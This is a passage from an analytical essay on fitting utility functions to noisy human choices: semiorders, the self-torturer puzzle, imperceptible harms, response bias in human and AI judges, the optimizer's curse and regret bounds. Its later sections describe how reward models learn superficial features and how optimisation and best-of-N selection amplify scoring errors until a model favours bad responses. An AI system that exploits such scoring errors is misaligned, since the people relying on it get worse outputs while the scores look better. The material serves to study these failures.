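Koida's model allows for both sorts of tie. Some occur because the person has trouble telling the options apart, and a big enough difference in the same direction would break them. Others come from uncertainty about one's own tastes, as if the person had several utility functions and ranked options only where all of them agreed. Exact indifference differs from both, because adding a dollar to one of two equally good options should settle the choice.

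If the person has no preference between the gamble and either $100 or $102, a fitted function that values the gamble at $101.30 is wrong to rank them at all, because there is no true order for it to match or reverse. The ranking can still be useful because it is consistent. Someone willing to swap any options they have no preference between might exchange $102 for the gamble and then the gamble for $100, losing $2. A program maximising the fitted function would never make both swaps.

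### Thresholds as units of welfare

In 1881, Francis Edgeworth used the threshold for a different purpose, to compare one person's welfare with another's. He took the smallest noticeable improvement as the unit, writing that "just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable".

Argenziano and Gilboa defend dividing each person's utility by the smallest difference that person can notice, then adding up the results. In one example, two colleagues want the only parking space beside their building, and one of them uses a wheelchair. If the other has to park further away and climb two steps, he may not notice the extra effort, but for the wheelchair user those steps are a serious obstacle. Counting noticeable differences therefore gives the space to the wheelchair user, as most people would. They also prove that if individuals and society all have semiordered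 preferences, and a weak condition links individual preferences to social ones, then society must weight people's utilities in this way.

This gives a reasonable answer about parking, but it is doubtful as a general measure of welfare. People could exaggerate their sensitivity, which is one reason Argenziano and Gilboa suggest using health and age as stand-ins. Even if everyone reported honestly, the measure would give extra weight to people who notice smaller differences for reasons unrelated to need. If practice with lottery questions made someone's choices more precise, the same outcomes would count for more units of welfare.

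On this view, the fitted function can be wrong about how many thresholds separate two options. Two nearly tied options differ by less than one threshold, and the person's choices give little evidence of how much less. These small differences may still matter when added up. If two people each lose 0.6 of a threshold, the sum falls by 1.2, although neither notices a loss.

### The self-torturer

Small differences can also add up for one person. In a 1990 puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn, someone wears a device that delivers a constant electric current. Its dial runs from 0 to 1,000, and neighbouring settings feel the same. Once a week she may turn the dial up by one in return for $10,000, but she can never turn it back. Each step seems worth taking. At the top she has $10 million and is in such pain that she would return all the money to go back to 0.

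The money creates this cycle by turning each tie about pain into a definite preference for the next setting. A semiorder alone doesn't produce it, because strict preferences in a semiorder can't form a cycle. A person with cyclic preferences can be led into a loss one trade at a time.

Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005) argue in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* that Quinn's description is impossible. Suppose the person tries the settings beforehand and records how each one feels, using phrases such as "no discomfort" and "great pain". If each setting produced the same mix of reports as the next, setting 1,000 would produce the same mix as setting 0. At least one step must therefore change how she feels, or how likely she is to feel a certain way.

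They compare her to a meter that shows only whole kilovolts. If the voltage rises in tiny steps, one of those steps will still move the reading from 0 to 1. They conclude that no change in a series like Quinn's can be so small that people always fail to detect it, which counts against a fixed threshold of the kind Luce described.

Two settings may still feel identical when the person moves directly between them. In one example, when she experiences settings 750 and 751 one right after the other, she reports "great pain" half the time at each. When she comes to each from setting 0, she reports it 51% of the time at 750 and 49% at 751, and otherwise reports "very great pain". Like the third option in a semiorder, setting 0 reveals a difference that direct comparison does not.

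Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy had made a similar argument in 1997. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, illustrate it with a person who calls one setting "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and "moderately painful" otherwise. She calls the next setting "slightly painful" 96% of the time. Arntzenius and McCarthy say she should treat this drop as evidence of more pain and weigh the expected increase against the money.

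Tenenbaum and Raffman object that she may care only about how she feels now. Even if she would report the two settings differently on other occasions, that doesn't show that they feel different on this one. They also think the puzzle remains when there is no uncertainty about pain. Suppose every cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. Each choice to smoke is then the same trade-off, so there is no point at which a smoker with stable preferences should start refusing.

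A defender of expected utility can accept that conclusion. If the pleasure of a lifetime's cigarettes isn't worth the total risk, then a single cigarette isn't worth its share of that risk, and people who think otherwise are probably underweighting a small probability. Tenenbaum and Raffman instead keep the person's step-by-step preferences and judge her conduct against a "vague project", which has no definite moment of completion. Avoiding a life of serious pain could be such a project. On their account, a person can follow a reasonable preference at every step and still defeat the project.

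A utility function fitted to the person's clear preferences would have to assign some disutility to the increase in pain from the first setting to the last. Maximising it might then mean stopping at 312, although she can't feel the difference between 312 and 313. The exact number would not be very reliable, but the advice to stop well before 1,000 would be sound.

### Imperceptible harms

Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, describes a version of the puzzle in which a different person takes each step. Each of 1,000 people can raise a hand, and the number of raised hands sets the level of a machine that causes one victim discomfort, from none at level 0 to horrible discomfort at level 1,000. The victim can't distinguish neighbouring levels, so each person might say that raising a hand does no harm.

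Derek Parfit held in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because of effects that nobody perceives. He suggested that readers who doubted this could instead judge what a group does together.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, compares cases of seemingly imperceptible harm with cases where an occasional act triggers a large effect. The blog post *consequentialism and individual impact* (2011) gives the example of buying a chicken. If the shop orders N more chickens once every N sales, a purchase has a 1-in-N chance of causing N deaths, or one expected death. Kagan argues that a series of supposedly imperceptible harms must also contain steps at which the victim would report feeling worse. Someone who doesn't know where those steps are should treat every step in the series as carrying some expected harm.

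In *Making a vague difference*, Gunnemyr (2024) finds problems with two versions of Kagan's argument. One assumes that if people can't tell A from B or B from C, they can't tell A from C, which need not hold in a semiorder. The other assumes that when two cases seem alike, comparing each with some third case can always reveal the difference. Nishimura's theorem guarantees this for a semiorder on a long enough continuous scale, but people's experiences may not form such a scale.

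Elga's own argument compares two lotteries instead of relying on what the victim reports. Each lottery has tickets numbered from 1 to 1,000. In the milder lottery, a ticket sets the machine one level below its number, so ticket 1 gives level 0 and ticket 1,000 gives level 999. In the harsher lottery, a ticket sets the machine at the level that matches its number.

Whichever ticket comes up, the harsher lottery gives a level only one higher than the milder lottery does. If no single step makes the victim worse off, choosing the harsher lottery can't make the victim worse off on any ticket, so choosing it should be permissible. But both lotteries give the same chances of levels 1 to 999, and differ only in that the harsher one has a 1-in-1,000 chance of level 1,000 where the milder one has the same chance of level 0. The harsher lottery is therefore clearly worse for the victim, so at least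 one step must do harm.

Someone could avoid the conclusion by denying that an act is always permissible if it leaves the victim no worse off, however the lottery turns out. They could also say that a 1-in-1,000 chance is too small to make one lottery worse than another, as a strict threshold on expected utility would imply. Elga's comparison with lottery tickets makes this hard to believe, because nobody would swap a one-in-a-million chance of $1 billion for an equal chance of a year of extreme discomfort.

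The argument doesn't identify the harmful step, and Elga notes that on some accounts of vagueness no particular step is the harmful one. A fitted function, however, has to assign a utility difference to every step. If level 1,000 is worth 1 unit of utility less than level 0, the function has to divide that unit among the steps, perhaps at 0.001 each. Any one of these values may be wrong, since some steps may do no harm and others more than their share. But a function that treated all 1,000 near-ties as exact ties would certainly be wrong, because it would assign the same utility to both ends of the dial.

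## What does the fitted function contain where people cannot discriminate?

When two options are nearly tied, a person's answers split almost evenly, so they give little information about which option is better. The fitted function still contains a difference, and four things besides the person's preferences help to determine it. Sampling error comes from chance variation in the person's answers. The analyst's assumptions about the shape of the curve fill in values the person was never asked about. Response bias shifts close answers in a consistent direction. Some fitting methods also attribute noise in the person's choices to a preference, such as a dislike of risk.

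### Sampling error

Suppose a person chooses n times between the same two nearly tied lotteries. Under the noisy choice rule, the fitted difference in utility has a standard error of about 2σ/√n. With σ = 0.05 and 25 choices, the standard error is 0.02. If the true difference is 0.01, the fitted function will rank the worse lottery first about 31% of the time. With 400 choices, the standard error falls to 0.005 and the ranking is wrong about 2% of the time.

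Combining answers can therefore recover differences that single answers often miss. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers compared legal documents that AI had written at three intended levels of quality. Single comparisons matched the intended order 67% of the time, below the usual 75% threshold. But combining the comparisons for each task, about 50 on average, produced rankings that had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order.

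Discarding ties can make close comparisons look easier than they are. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) uses votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers. For a pair of chatbots closer than about 90% of other pairs, reliably detecting the difference takes 186 judgments if the analyst drops ties, and 300 if each tie counts as half a vote for each side. The closest pairs need thousands of judgments.

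Tests of reward models sometimes leave out near-ties as well. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in only 68% of 75 cases. Because "slightly better" judgments were inconsistent, the researchers tested models only on "much better" ones. A model could therefore do well on that test however it ranked near-ties.

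### The shape of the curve

Choices between lotteries give information about utility only at the payoffs in those lotteries. Suppose someone's utility is 0 at $0, 0.6 at $50 and 1 at $100, and nobody has asked about $75. Three common curves pass through all three points:

| Assumed curve | Utility of $75 |
|---|---|
| Straight segments | 0.800 |
| Power function | 0.809 |
| Exponential | 0.820 |

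If the analyst assumes only that more money is better and that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the last, the utility of $75 could be anywhere from 0.8 to 0.9. With σ at 0.05, that range is nearly two discrimination thresholds wide. A program using either of the first two curves would choose an 81.5% chance of $100 over a certain $75, while one using the exponential would take the $75. More answers about $0, $50 and $100 would not show which curve is right, no matter how many the analyst collected.

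Chen and Liu's proof that straight segments fit the choices as well as any other curve has the same implication, since the choices then give no evidence for a more rounded one. But straight segments are also an assumption about risk. In this example, they make $75 for certain as good as a 50–50 chance of $50 or $100, although the person may clearly prefer the $75.

Asking about $75 would narrow the range, and the analyst could then ask about $60 and $90. This works until the remaining differences are too small for the person to detect. After that, the answers are mostly noise, and the assumed curve determines most of the detail in the fitted function.

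### The scale of utility

Choices determine only the ratio of utility differences to σ. Fixing the endpoints at 0 and 1 sets the scale only if σ is the same for every pair of options. If it isn't, the fitted function will exaggerate gaps between options that are easy to compare. The Los Angeles students reliably chose a dominant lottery that was worth barely more than the alternative, and with a single σ, only a large utility gap can explain this.

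Butler, Isoni and Loomes (2012), in *Testing the 'standard' model of stochastic choice under risk*, tested whether each lottery has its own fixed amount of noise. They gave 138 people in Norwich repeated choices involving a long shot (a 25% chance of £40) and a safer bet (a 65% or 90% chance of £10). Choices about the long shot seemed noisier than choices about the safer bet when the alternative was a sure sum, but less noisy when the alternative was a small chance of £60. The noise therefore depends on which two options the person is comparing, and Butler and colleagues warn that models without this feature could seriously misestimate preferences.

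The choice of scale can also distort estimates of risk aversion. Economists often assume that the utility of an amount m is m^(1−ω)/(1−ω), where a higher ω means more aversion to risk. (At ω = 1 they use the logarithm of m.) They then add random error, as in the noisy choice rule. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, apply this to a choice between $5 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $60 and a 90% chance of $1. With σ set to 1, the formulas give:

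| Risk aversion (ω) | Chance of taking the gamble |
|---|---|
| 0 | 87% |
| 0.19 | 49% |
| 0.75 | 22% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 44% |

When ω is above 0.75, the model predicts that a more cautious person is more likely to gamble, when they should be less likely to. As ω rises, the formula brings the utilities of all these amounts closer to zero. The gap between the options shrinks while σ stays the same, so the predicted probability of gambling gets closer to 50%. A smaller σ makes the dip in this probability deeper but doesn't move the turning point.

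Someone who takes this gamble a third of the time could therefore have an ω of about 0.32 or 2. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the same reversal occurs at some level of risk aversion for every pair of gambles in which one is riskier and neither dominates. It also occurs with the exponential utility function.

They then estimated risk aversion from 253 people's choices. The average ω was 0.66 in the additive-error model and 0.75 in a model where each person's risk aversion varies randomly. For the most cautious people, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. Nobody knows these people's true risk aversion, but the estimates from the same choices differed noticeably depending on where the analyst put the noise.

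In the $5 example, setting the utilities of $1 and $60 to 0 and 1 removes the reversal. The gamble's expected utility is then always 0.1, and the utility of $5 rises steadily with ω. Nathaniel Wilcox proposed scaling each choice by its own range of utilities in this way, but Apesteguia and Ballester show that the reversal can still occur when the gambles involve more than three possible outcomes.

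### Noise that looks like risk aversion

Someone who cares only about how much money they make on average can appear to dislike risk if they perceive amounts imprecisely. *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2021) models a person who reads an amount correctly but has only a rough sense of its size. This sense of size varies randomly around the logarithm of the true amount, with a spread of ν, so the typical error is proportional to the amount.

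The person also has some idea of which amounts are typical, and the logarithms of those amounts have a spread of s. An unusually high impression is probably partly error, so the best estimate is closer to the typical amount than the impression is. On the logarithmic scale, the best estimate lies a fraction β = s²/(s² + ν²) of the way from the typical amount to the impression.

Suppose the choice is between a sure amount C and a probability p of a larger amount X. The person gambles if p times their estimate of X is more than their estimate of C. They then accept half the time when

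X/C = (1/p)^(1/β)

Without noise, β is 1, and a 50% chance of $20 is worth exactly $10. If β is 0.9, the prize has to be about $21.60 before the person chooses the gamble over a sure $10 half the time, and if β is 0.8, about $23.80. The person's estimates of large prizes shrink more than their estimates of smaller sure amounts, so gambles look worse than they are.

An analyst who ignored this would fit a utility curve proportional to X^β and conclude that the person dislikes risk. A program using that curve would then turn down profitable gambles for someone who wanted as much money as possible on average, even though the program can read the amounts exactly and doesn't have to shrink them.

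Khaw, Li and Woodford gave 20 Columbia students several hundred choices each between a sure amount, from $5.55 to $31.40, and a 58% chance of up to four times as much. The awkward numbers discouraged exact arithmetic. As the imprecise-perception model predicts, students' willingness to gamble depended mainly on the ratio of the prize to the sure amount, though the pattern was weaker at $31.40. Students whose choices were noisier also tended to need a larger prize before they would gamble. The usual additive-error models don't predict this link, because they treat noise and risk aversion as independent. The imprecise-perception model also predicted choices better than additive-error models with the same number of parameters.

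A correlation among about 20 students doesn't prove that their caution was a mistake, since people who pay less attention might also choose the safe option by default. A replication by Garcia and colleagues (2018) makes this explanation less likely, because people who were worse at judging which of two displays contained more items also made noisier and more cautious choices. Khaw and colleagues don't claim that all caution comes from noise, and they accept that extra money may really matter less to people when the stakes are large.

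*Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2022) reports a later experiment that asked 28 people how much they would pay for various lotteries. As the prize grew, people's bids fell relative to the lottery's average payoff. The paper's model predicts this decline for bids but not for choices between a lottery and a sure amount. Someone could therefore answer both kinds of question as well as their perception allowed and still leave the analyst with two different utility functions.

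Khaw and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ryan Oprea in which people valued a guaranteed fraction of a sum, instead of a lottery that paid the whole sum with that probability. Their valuations showed much the same biases even though the payment carried no risk, so the biases are hard to explain as an attitude to risk.

### Extrapolating from a $5 difference

A small error can have much larger effects when we extrapolate the fitted function to bigger stakes. Suppose someone always rejects a 50–50 bet to lose $100 or gain $110, which is worth $5 on average, however rich they are. *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (Rabin, 2000) proves that if this person maximises the expected utility of wealth, and each extra dollar adds no more utility than the last, they must also reject a 50–50 bet to lose $1,000 or gain any amount at all.

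We can divide the person's wealth into blocks of $110 and define one unit as the utility of the block just below their current wealth.

1. Rejecting the small bet means that the next $110 would add no more utility than the last $100 did. Those $100 are the least valuable part of the block, so they are worth at most 10/11 of a unit.
2. The same argument applies at every higher level of wealth, so each block is worth at most 10/11 as much as the one below it. The total for all the blocks above, 10/11 + (10/11)² + …, is 10 units. No gain can be worth more than that.
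3. Below the current level, each block is worth at least 1.1 times as much as the one above it. Nine blocks come to $990 and are worth at least 1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁸, or about 13.6 units.

Losing $1,000 therefore costs more than 13.6 units, and even an infinite gain adds at most 10.

Ordinary fitting methods can produce functions like this. An exponential curve fitted to someone who is exactly indifferent to the small bet implies that they would reject any 50–50 bet with a possible loss above about $760, however large the prize.

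The conclusion is absurd even if the person rejects the small bet only below a certain level of wealth. The forum post *Risk aversion does not explain people's betting behaviours* gives the example of someone who refuses to risk $50 to win $55 whenever they have less than $20,000. With $15,000, they would have to reject a 50–50 bet to lose $1,500 or gain $150,000.

Random error alone can't explain consistent refusal, because someone who valued the bet at $5 with some noise would accept it more than half the time. But people can refuse for reasons unrelated to how much they value wealth. Commenters on the post suggested that anyone offering such good odds may know something about the coin, and that small bets may not be worth the trouble. People may also mind losing money more than they enjoy winning it. A function of wealth can't represent these reasons, so the fitting method attributes the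 refusals to curvature.

An alternative is to fit utility to gains and losses instead of total wealth. *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (Schechter, 2006) cites Cox and Sadiraj's reply to Rabin that expected utility of income avoids the problem. But the value of an outcome then depends on how the questioner describes it. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked some people to imagine receiving 1,000 and then choosing between 500 more and a 50% chance of 1,000 more. They asked others to imagine receiving 2,000 and then choosing between losing 500 and a 50% chance of losing 1,000. Both problems offer the same final amounts, either 1,500 for certain or an equal chance of 1,000 or 2,000, but most people took the sure amount in the first and gambled in the second.

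### Response bias

With response bias, a person acts on Δ + b plus random error, where Δ is the true utility difference and b is the bias. If Δ is much larger than b, the bias makes little difference. If Δ is smaller than b and b favours the worse option, most answers will be wrong. Someone who knows what causes the bias could also use it deliberately to influence people's answers.

Developers now use AI judges as well as people to compare responses, and most recent measurements concern AI judges. Many of these judges strongly prefer whichever response they see first. The panel in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) chose the first response 77.8% of the time. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) examined ties, where four calls to the same judge split evenly between two responses. In 905 of 929 ties for one judge, Qwen, all four calls picked the first-shown response, so the order decided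 every vote in those ties. Human annotators seem less prone to this. Those in *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese-language reward models, showed no significant preference for either position.

Showing each pair in both orders cancels the tilt, but a model that ignores order treats the bias as noise. *OSCAR* (2026) shows that for nearly equal responses, the judge's apparent sensitivity to quality is multiplied by 1 − D², where D is the rate at which the judge picks the first of two equal responses minus the rate at which it picks the second. If the judge picks the first 80% of the time, D is 0.6, so apparent sensitivity falls by 36% and σ looks about 1.6 times its true size.

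The evidence on length is more mixed. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), AI judges and human annotators favoured the longer response about equally often when the lengths were similar, but AI judges favoured it 9.1 percentage points more often than people did when it was at least twice as long. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), AI judges ranked the longer response higher in only 53.7% of about 149,000 comparisons. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that length and politeness each had little influence on the choices in a widely used Anthropic dataset. The *Cheems* annotators tended to favour the longer response when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when the difference was very large.

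Developers create some training pairs without comparing the responses, by labelling the stronger model's response as the better one. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the preferred response was longer in about 82% of pairs made with two Qwen models of different sizes, and in 55% of pairs in another dataset.

A preference for longer responses is not necessarily a bias. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often want detail, which makes responses longer. If someone chooses a long, thorough response over a short, vague one, we can't tell from that choice whether they preferred the length or the thoroughness.

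AI judges also tend to favour familiar styles. In nine of twelve combinations of judge and related model, the *PRIMEAPE* judges favoured the related model's responses by 5 to 11 percentage points. The effect was larger for overall quality and naturalness than for safety, perhaps because the first two are more subjective. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds a smaller effect in reward models. Familiarity with a model's style accounted for about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, but 4–16% for individual models.

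Few of these measurements separate near-ties from easy comparisons, so the tilt among close pairs could be much larger even where the average is only a few points. Under the noisy choice rule, bias should matter most for these pairs, and the results for Qwen's ties fit that prediction.

### Why more answers do not remove bias

Suppose one option is better by 0.01, response bias favours the other by 0.02, and σ is 0.05. People then choose the better option about 45% of the time. As answers accumulate, the fitted difference approaches −0.01, which is the true difference minus the bias.

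| Number of answers | Chance of the wrong order without bias | Chance of the wrong order with bias |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 31% | 69% |
| 400 | 2% | 98% |
| 10,000 | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |

Collecting more answers makes the fitted function a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The harm this does depends on the true differences in utility between the options that an optimiser ends up choosing.

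Asking more people helps only if their biases point in different directions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that they often don't. When the researchers removed the least consistent annotators from two datasets of human ratings, the majority's judgement of whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings shifted by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If those annotators had only made random errors in both directions, the averages should have changed much less. But those annotators may also have had different values from everyone else, so removing them may have discarded real disagreement as well as bias.

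Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a 75–25 split can be good evidence of a weak preference. The same split could also come from people with no preference who are responding to the wording or the order. The noisy choice rule gives the same fitted difference in both cases, and further answers to the same question would only reproduce the split.

The training process can also add to the bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that features such as length often go along with quality in the training data, so a reward model can predict many choices correctly by scoring length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared people's preferences with those of trained models on pairs of responses that differed in one superficial feature. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's, so the models had learned to reward features that people,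 if anything, slightly disliked.

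## How much can be lost by optimising the fitted function?

Choosing the worse of two nearly tied options loses less than one discrimination threshold, and the average loss is smaller still. In the earlier example with 25 unbiased answers and a true gap of 0.01, the fitted function ranked the worse option first 31% of the time, so an optimiser would lose 0.0031 on average. With the same standard error, the average loss is at most about 0.0034 for any gap, because each mistake loses less when the gap is smaller and mistakes are less frequent when it is larger.

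The losses can be much larger when the same error affects many people, when the optimiser searches through many options, or when it finds options unlike any the person has judged.

### The 2ε bound

Regret is the true utility of the best available option minus that of the option chosen. It is limited if the fitted utility of every outcome is within ε of its true utility. A lottery's expected utility is an average over its outcomes, so its fitted expected utility is then also within ε of the true value. Let A be the option with the highest fitted utility and B the one with the highest true utility.

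1. A's true utility is at least its fitted utility minus ε.
2. A's fitted utility is at least as high as B's, since the optimiser chose A.
3. B's fitted utility is at least its true utility minus ε.

A is therefore at most 2ε worse than B, however many options there are. No smaller limit holds without further assumptions. For example, if A is truly worth 0.50 and B 0.52, errors of 0.01 in opposite directions put both at 0.51, and the optimiser might choose A.

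The same steps show that regret is at most the error in A's fitted utility minus the error in B's. An error that raises every option's fitted utility by the same amount therefore causes no regret.

The argument assumes that the person has a true utility function and that the optimiser uses the right probabilities. It also requires ε to be the largest error over every outcome the optimiser could bring about, which can be large even when the average error is small.

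### Large stakes

Even if all these assumptions hold, 2ε may be a large loss. Suppose a catastrophe has utility 0, the best possible future has utility 1, and ε is 0.01. The bound then allows a loss of 0.02, which is as bad as exchanging a guaranteed best future for a 98% chance of it and a 2% chance of catastrophe. If the endpoints were losing $100 and gaining $100, the same loss would be worth roughly $4.

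An ε of 0.01 would also be hard to achieve, because it is less than a fifth of the illustrative discrimination threshold of 0.055. If errors were as large as that threshold, the bound would allow a loss equal to 11 percentage points of catastrophe risk.

The bound covers one choice between complete outcomes, such as whole futures. If a system scores each decision separately, it could lose up to 0.02 every time. Fifty decisions, each with an independent 2% risk of catastrophe, would carry a total risk of about 64%.

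### Small utilities

An error far smaller than 0.01 can reverse an important decision. Suppose a mild injury is truly as bad as a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, but the person's answers imply it is as bad as a 1-in-10,000 risk. On the earlier scale from death at 0 to full health at 1, the error is 0.00009, far below the discrimination threshold.

A health programme for a million people would prevent 50,000 of these injuries and cause one expected death. An optimiser would approve the programme, because the fitted function counts the 50,000 injuries together as being as bad as five deaths. They are actually as bad as half a death, so the optimiser should reject the programme.

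This mistake doesn't depend on adding up different people's utilities. The programme gives each participant a 5% chance of avoiding an injury, which raises their true expected utility by 0.0000005, and a one-in-a-million risk of death, which lowers it by 0.000001. Someone who knew the true values would decline to take part.

The 2ε bound still holds, but it is too loose to help here. With an ε of 0.00009 per person, it allows a loss equivalent to 180 deaths among a million people. The decision depends on how bad an injury is relative to death, and the fitted function overstates that ratio by a factor of ten. An optimiser using this function would approve the same programme even if it caused 4.9 expected deaths.

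The opposite error would block good programmes. If the fitted function made the injury only as bad as a one-in-a-million risk of death, the optimiser would reject a programme that prevented 50,000 injuries but caused 0.1 expected deaths.

A tenfold error is plausible for risks this small. In the chemical-plant experiment described earlier, people judged the danger about the same even when the chance of an accident varied a hundredfold.

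### The optimizer's curse

When many options are searched, the one with the highest fitted utility is likely to be overestimated, even if each fitted utility is right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and calculated its size for equally good options with independent, normally distributed errors. The table gives their figures for up to ten options, and the same calculation for larger searches.

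| Number of equally good options | Average overestimate of the top option, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

With a standard error of 0.02, the best of a million options looks about 0.097 better than it is, which is nearly two discrimination thresholds. Choosing it loses nothing, however, because the options are all equally good. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, likewise describes the curse as an overly optimistic estimate and notes that the decision may still be a good one.

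The overestimate matters when the optimiser compares the top option with something outside the search. Suppose all million options are 0.05 worse than the status quo, and the optimiser has the exact utility of the status quo. The top option will typically look about 0.047 better than the status quo, so the optimiser will choose it and lose 0.05.

This can happen with a single option too. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that is harmful by one standard error. If a system adopts such changes only when they appear beneficial, it overestimates the ones it adopts by 1.53 standard errors on average.

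In *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof that an optimiser never underestimates its choice on average if each estimate is unbiased. The chosen option's fitted utility is at least that of the truly best option, whose fitted utility equals its true utility on average. It also follows that average regret can't exceed the average overestimate.

Regret is usually smaller than that. Smith and Winkler also considered three options separated by equal gaps. Their 2007 correction fixed a simulation error that had made the overestimates too small. At a gap of one standard error, the overestimate is 0.54 instead of 0.22. The last column below follows from the same assumptions.

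| Gap between neighbouring options | Chance of choosing the best | Average overestimate | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.05 |

All the figures except the percentages are in standard errors. Regret is highest when the gaps are about as large as the errors.

Ignoring fine distinctions also loses value. In an example from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), an AI judge gives four responses the same top score. Choosing among them at random gives an average quality of 0.74, while the best has a quality of 0.90.

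Optimisation can do a lot of good despite the winner's curse if the options truly differ. Suppose the true utilities of a million options vary as much as the errors do, and both are normally distributed. By the formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, half of the top option's apparent lead over the average is then error. That option appears to be 6.9 standard errors better than average but is really 3.4 better. The option with the highest true utility is 4.9 better than average, so the optimiser captures about 70% of the possible gain.

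If the errors are normal, the overestimate also grows slowly as more options are searched. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the standard result that the largest of N independent standard normal values averages at most √(2 ln N). A search through 10²¹ equally good options would therefore overestimate the top one by less than ten standard errors on average.

These calculations assume independent errors. Smith and Winkler point out that positively correlated errors make the overestimate smaller. Errors in a fitted utility function are often correlated, because different lotteries share outcomes. If the function overvalues a holiday in Bangkok, it overvalues every lottery that includes it. This does little harm when all the lotteries offer the same chance of Bangkok, but an optimiser that can vary this chance will tend to make it too high.

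### Many features at once

An optimiser that controls many features can exploit a small error in each of them. Suppose an option has 100 features, each set anywhere from −1 to 1. Utility is 0.5 when every feature is at 0, and raising any feature by one unit truly adds 0.001, so the best option sets them all to 1 and has a utility of 0.6. Now suppose the fitted function overestimates the effect of half the features by 0.002 per unit and underestimates the effect of the rest by the same amount. Half of the features then appear to add 0.003 per unit, and the others appear to subtract 0.001.

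If a tester sets each feature to −1 or 1 at random, most of the errors cancel, and the typical error in an option's utility is √100 × 0.002, or 0.02. The optimiser sets each feature to whichever end gives the higher fitted utility. This is the wrong end for 50 of the 100 features. The resulting option has a fitted utility of 0.7 but a true utility of 0.5, no better than leaving every feature at 0.

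The error is now 0.2, ten times the typical error in the test, because all 100 errors push the fitted utility up. With 10,000 features it would be 100 times the typical error. The person couldn't reliably detect any individual mistake, since moving one feature from −1 to 1 changes true utility by only 0.002.

More comparisons reduce these errors, but only for features that differ between the compared options. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses utility functions that are weighted sums of d features, fitted to n choices between pairs. Its bound on the error shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), but covers only the error along directions in which the compared options differed. If two features always rose and fell together, their combined weight could be estimated from the choices, but not how to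 divide it between them.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that in some cases, maximising the fitted function loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons of the same kind the analyst collects. Rewards are measured in units of choice noise, so a loss of 0.1 is small. In the same cases, the loss shrinks towards zero if the optimiser marks down options that the data represent poorly.

### Rare options

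Analysts usually estimate the error of a fitted function from a sample of options, but an optimiser may choose options that the sample barely covers. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, describe a simple case in which a language model usually gives good responses but occasionally gives bad ones, which the scoring function wrongly prefers.

For example, suppose 99.9% of responses are good and 0.1% are bad. Good responses are truly worth 0 and bad ones −1, but the scoring function scores the bad ones +1. Its average error on ordinary responses is only 0.002. Training then multiplies the probability of each response by e^(t × score), where t is the strength of optimisation, and rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1.

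| Strength of optimisation (t) | Share of bad responses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 7 | 52% |
| 10 | 96% |

Dandapanthula and colleagues prove a bound on regret that applies to this kind of training. The bound is the product of t/2, the variance of the error in the sample, and a coverage factor, which depends on how much more common a response is from the optimised model than in the sample. At t = 10, the trained model gives bad responses about 957 times as often as the original model did, so the bound is large even though the error in the sample is small.

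In this example, optimisation leaves people worse off than if nobody had trained the model. Regret alone doesn't show this, because it compares the result with the best available option. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) instead compares the result with the present, and defines performance as catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set no higher than the present value.

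The same problem affects best-of-N selection, in which a system generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose 1 response in 2,500 has a true utility of 0.25 and a score of 0.75, while all the others have 0.7 for both. The root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large errors, is only 0.01.

If the system generates ten responses, it has a 0.4% chance of finding an overrated one, and the average loss is about 0.002. If it generates 2,500, the chance is 63% and the average loss is about 0.28. Someone who treated the 0.01 as ε in the 2ε bound would expect to lose at most 0.02.

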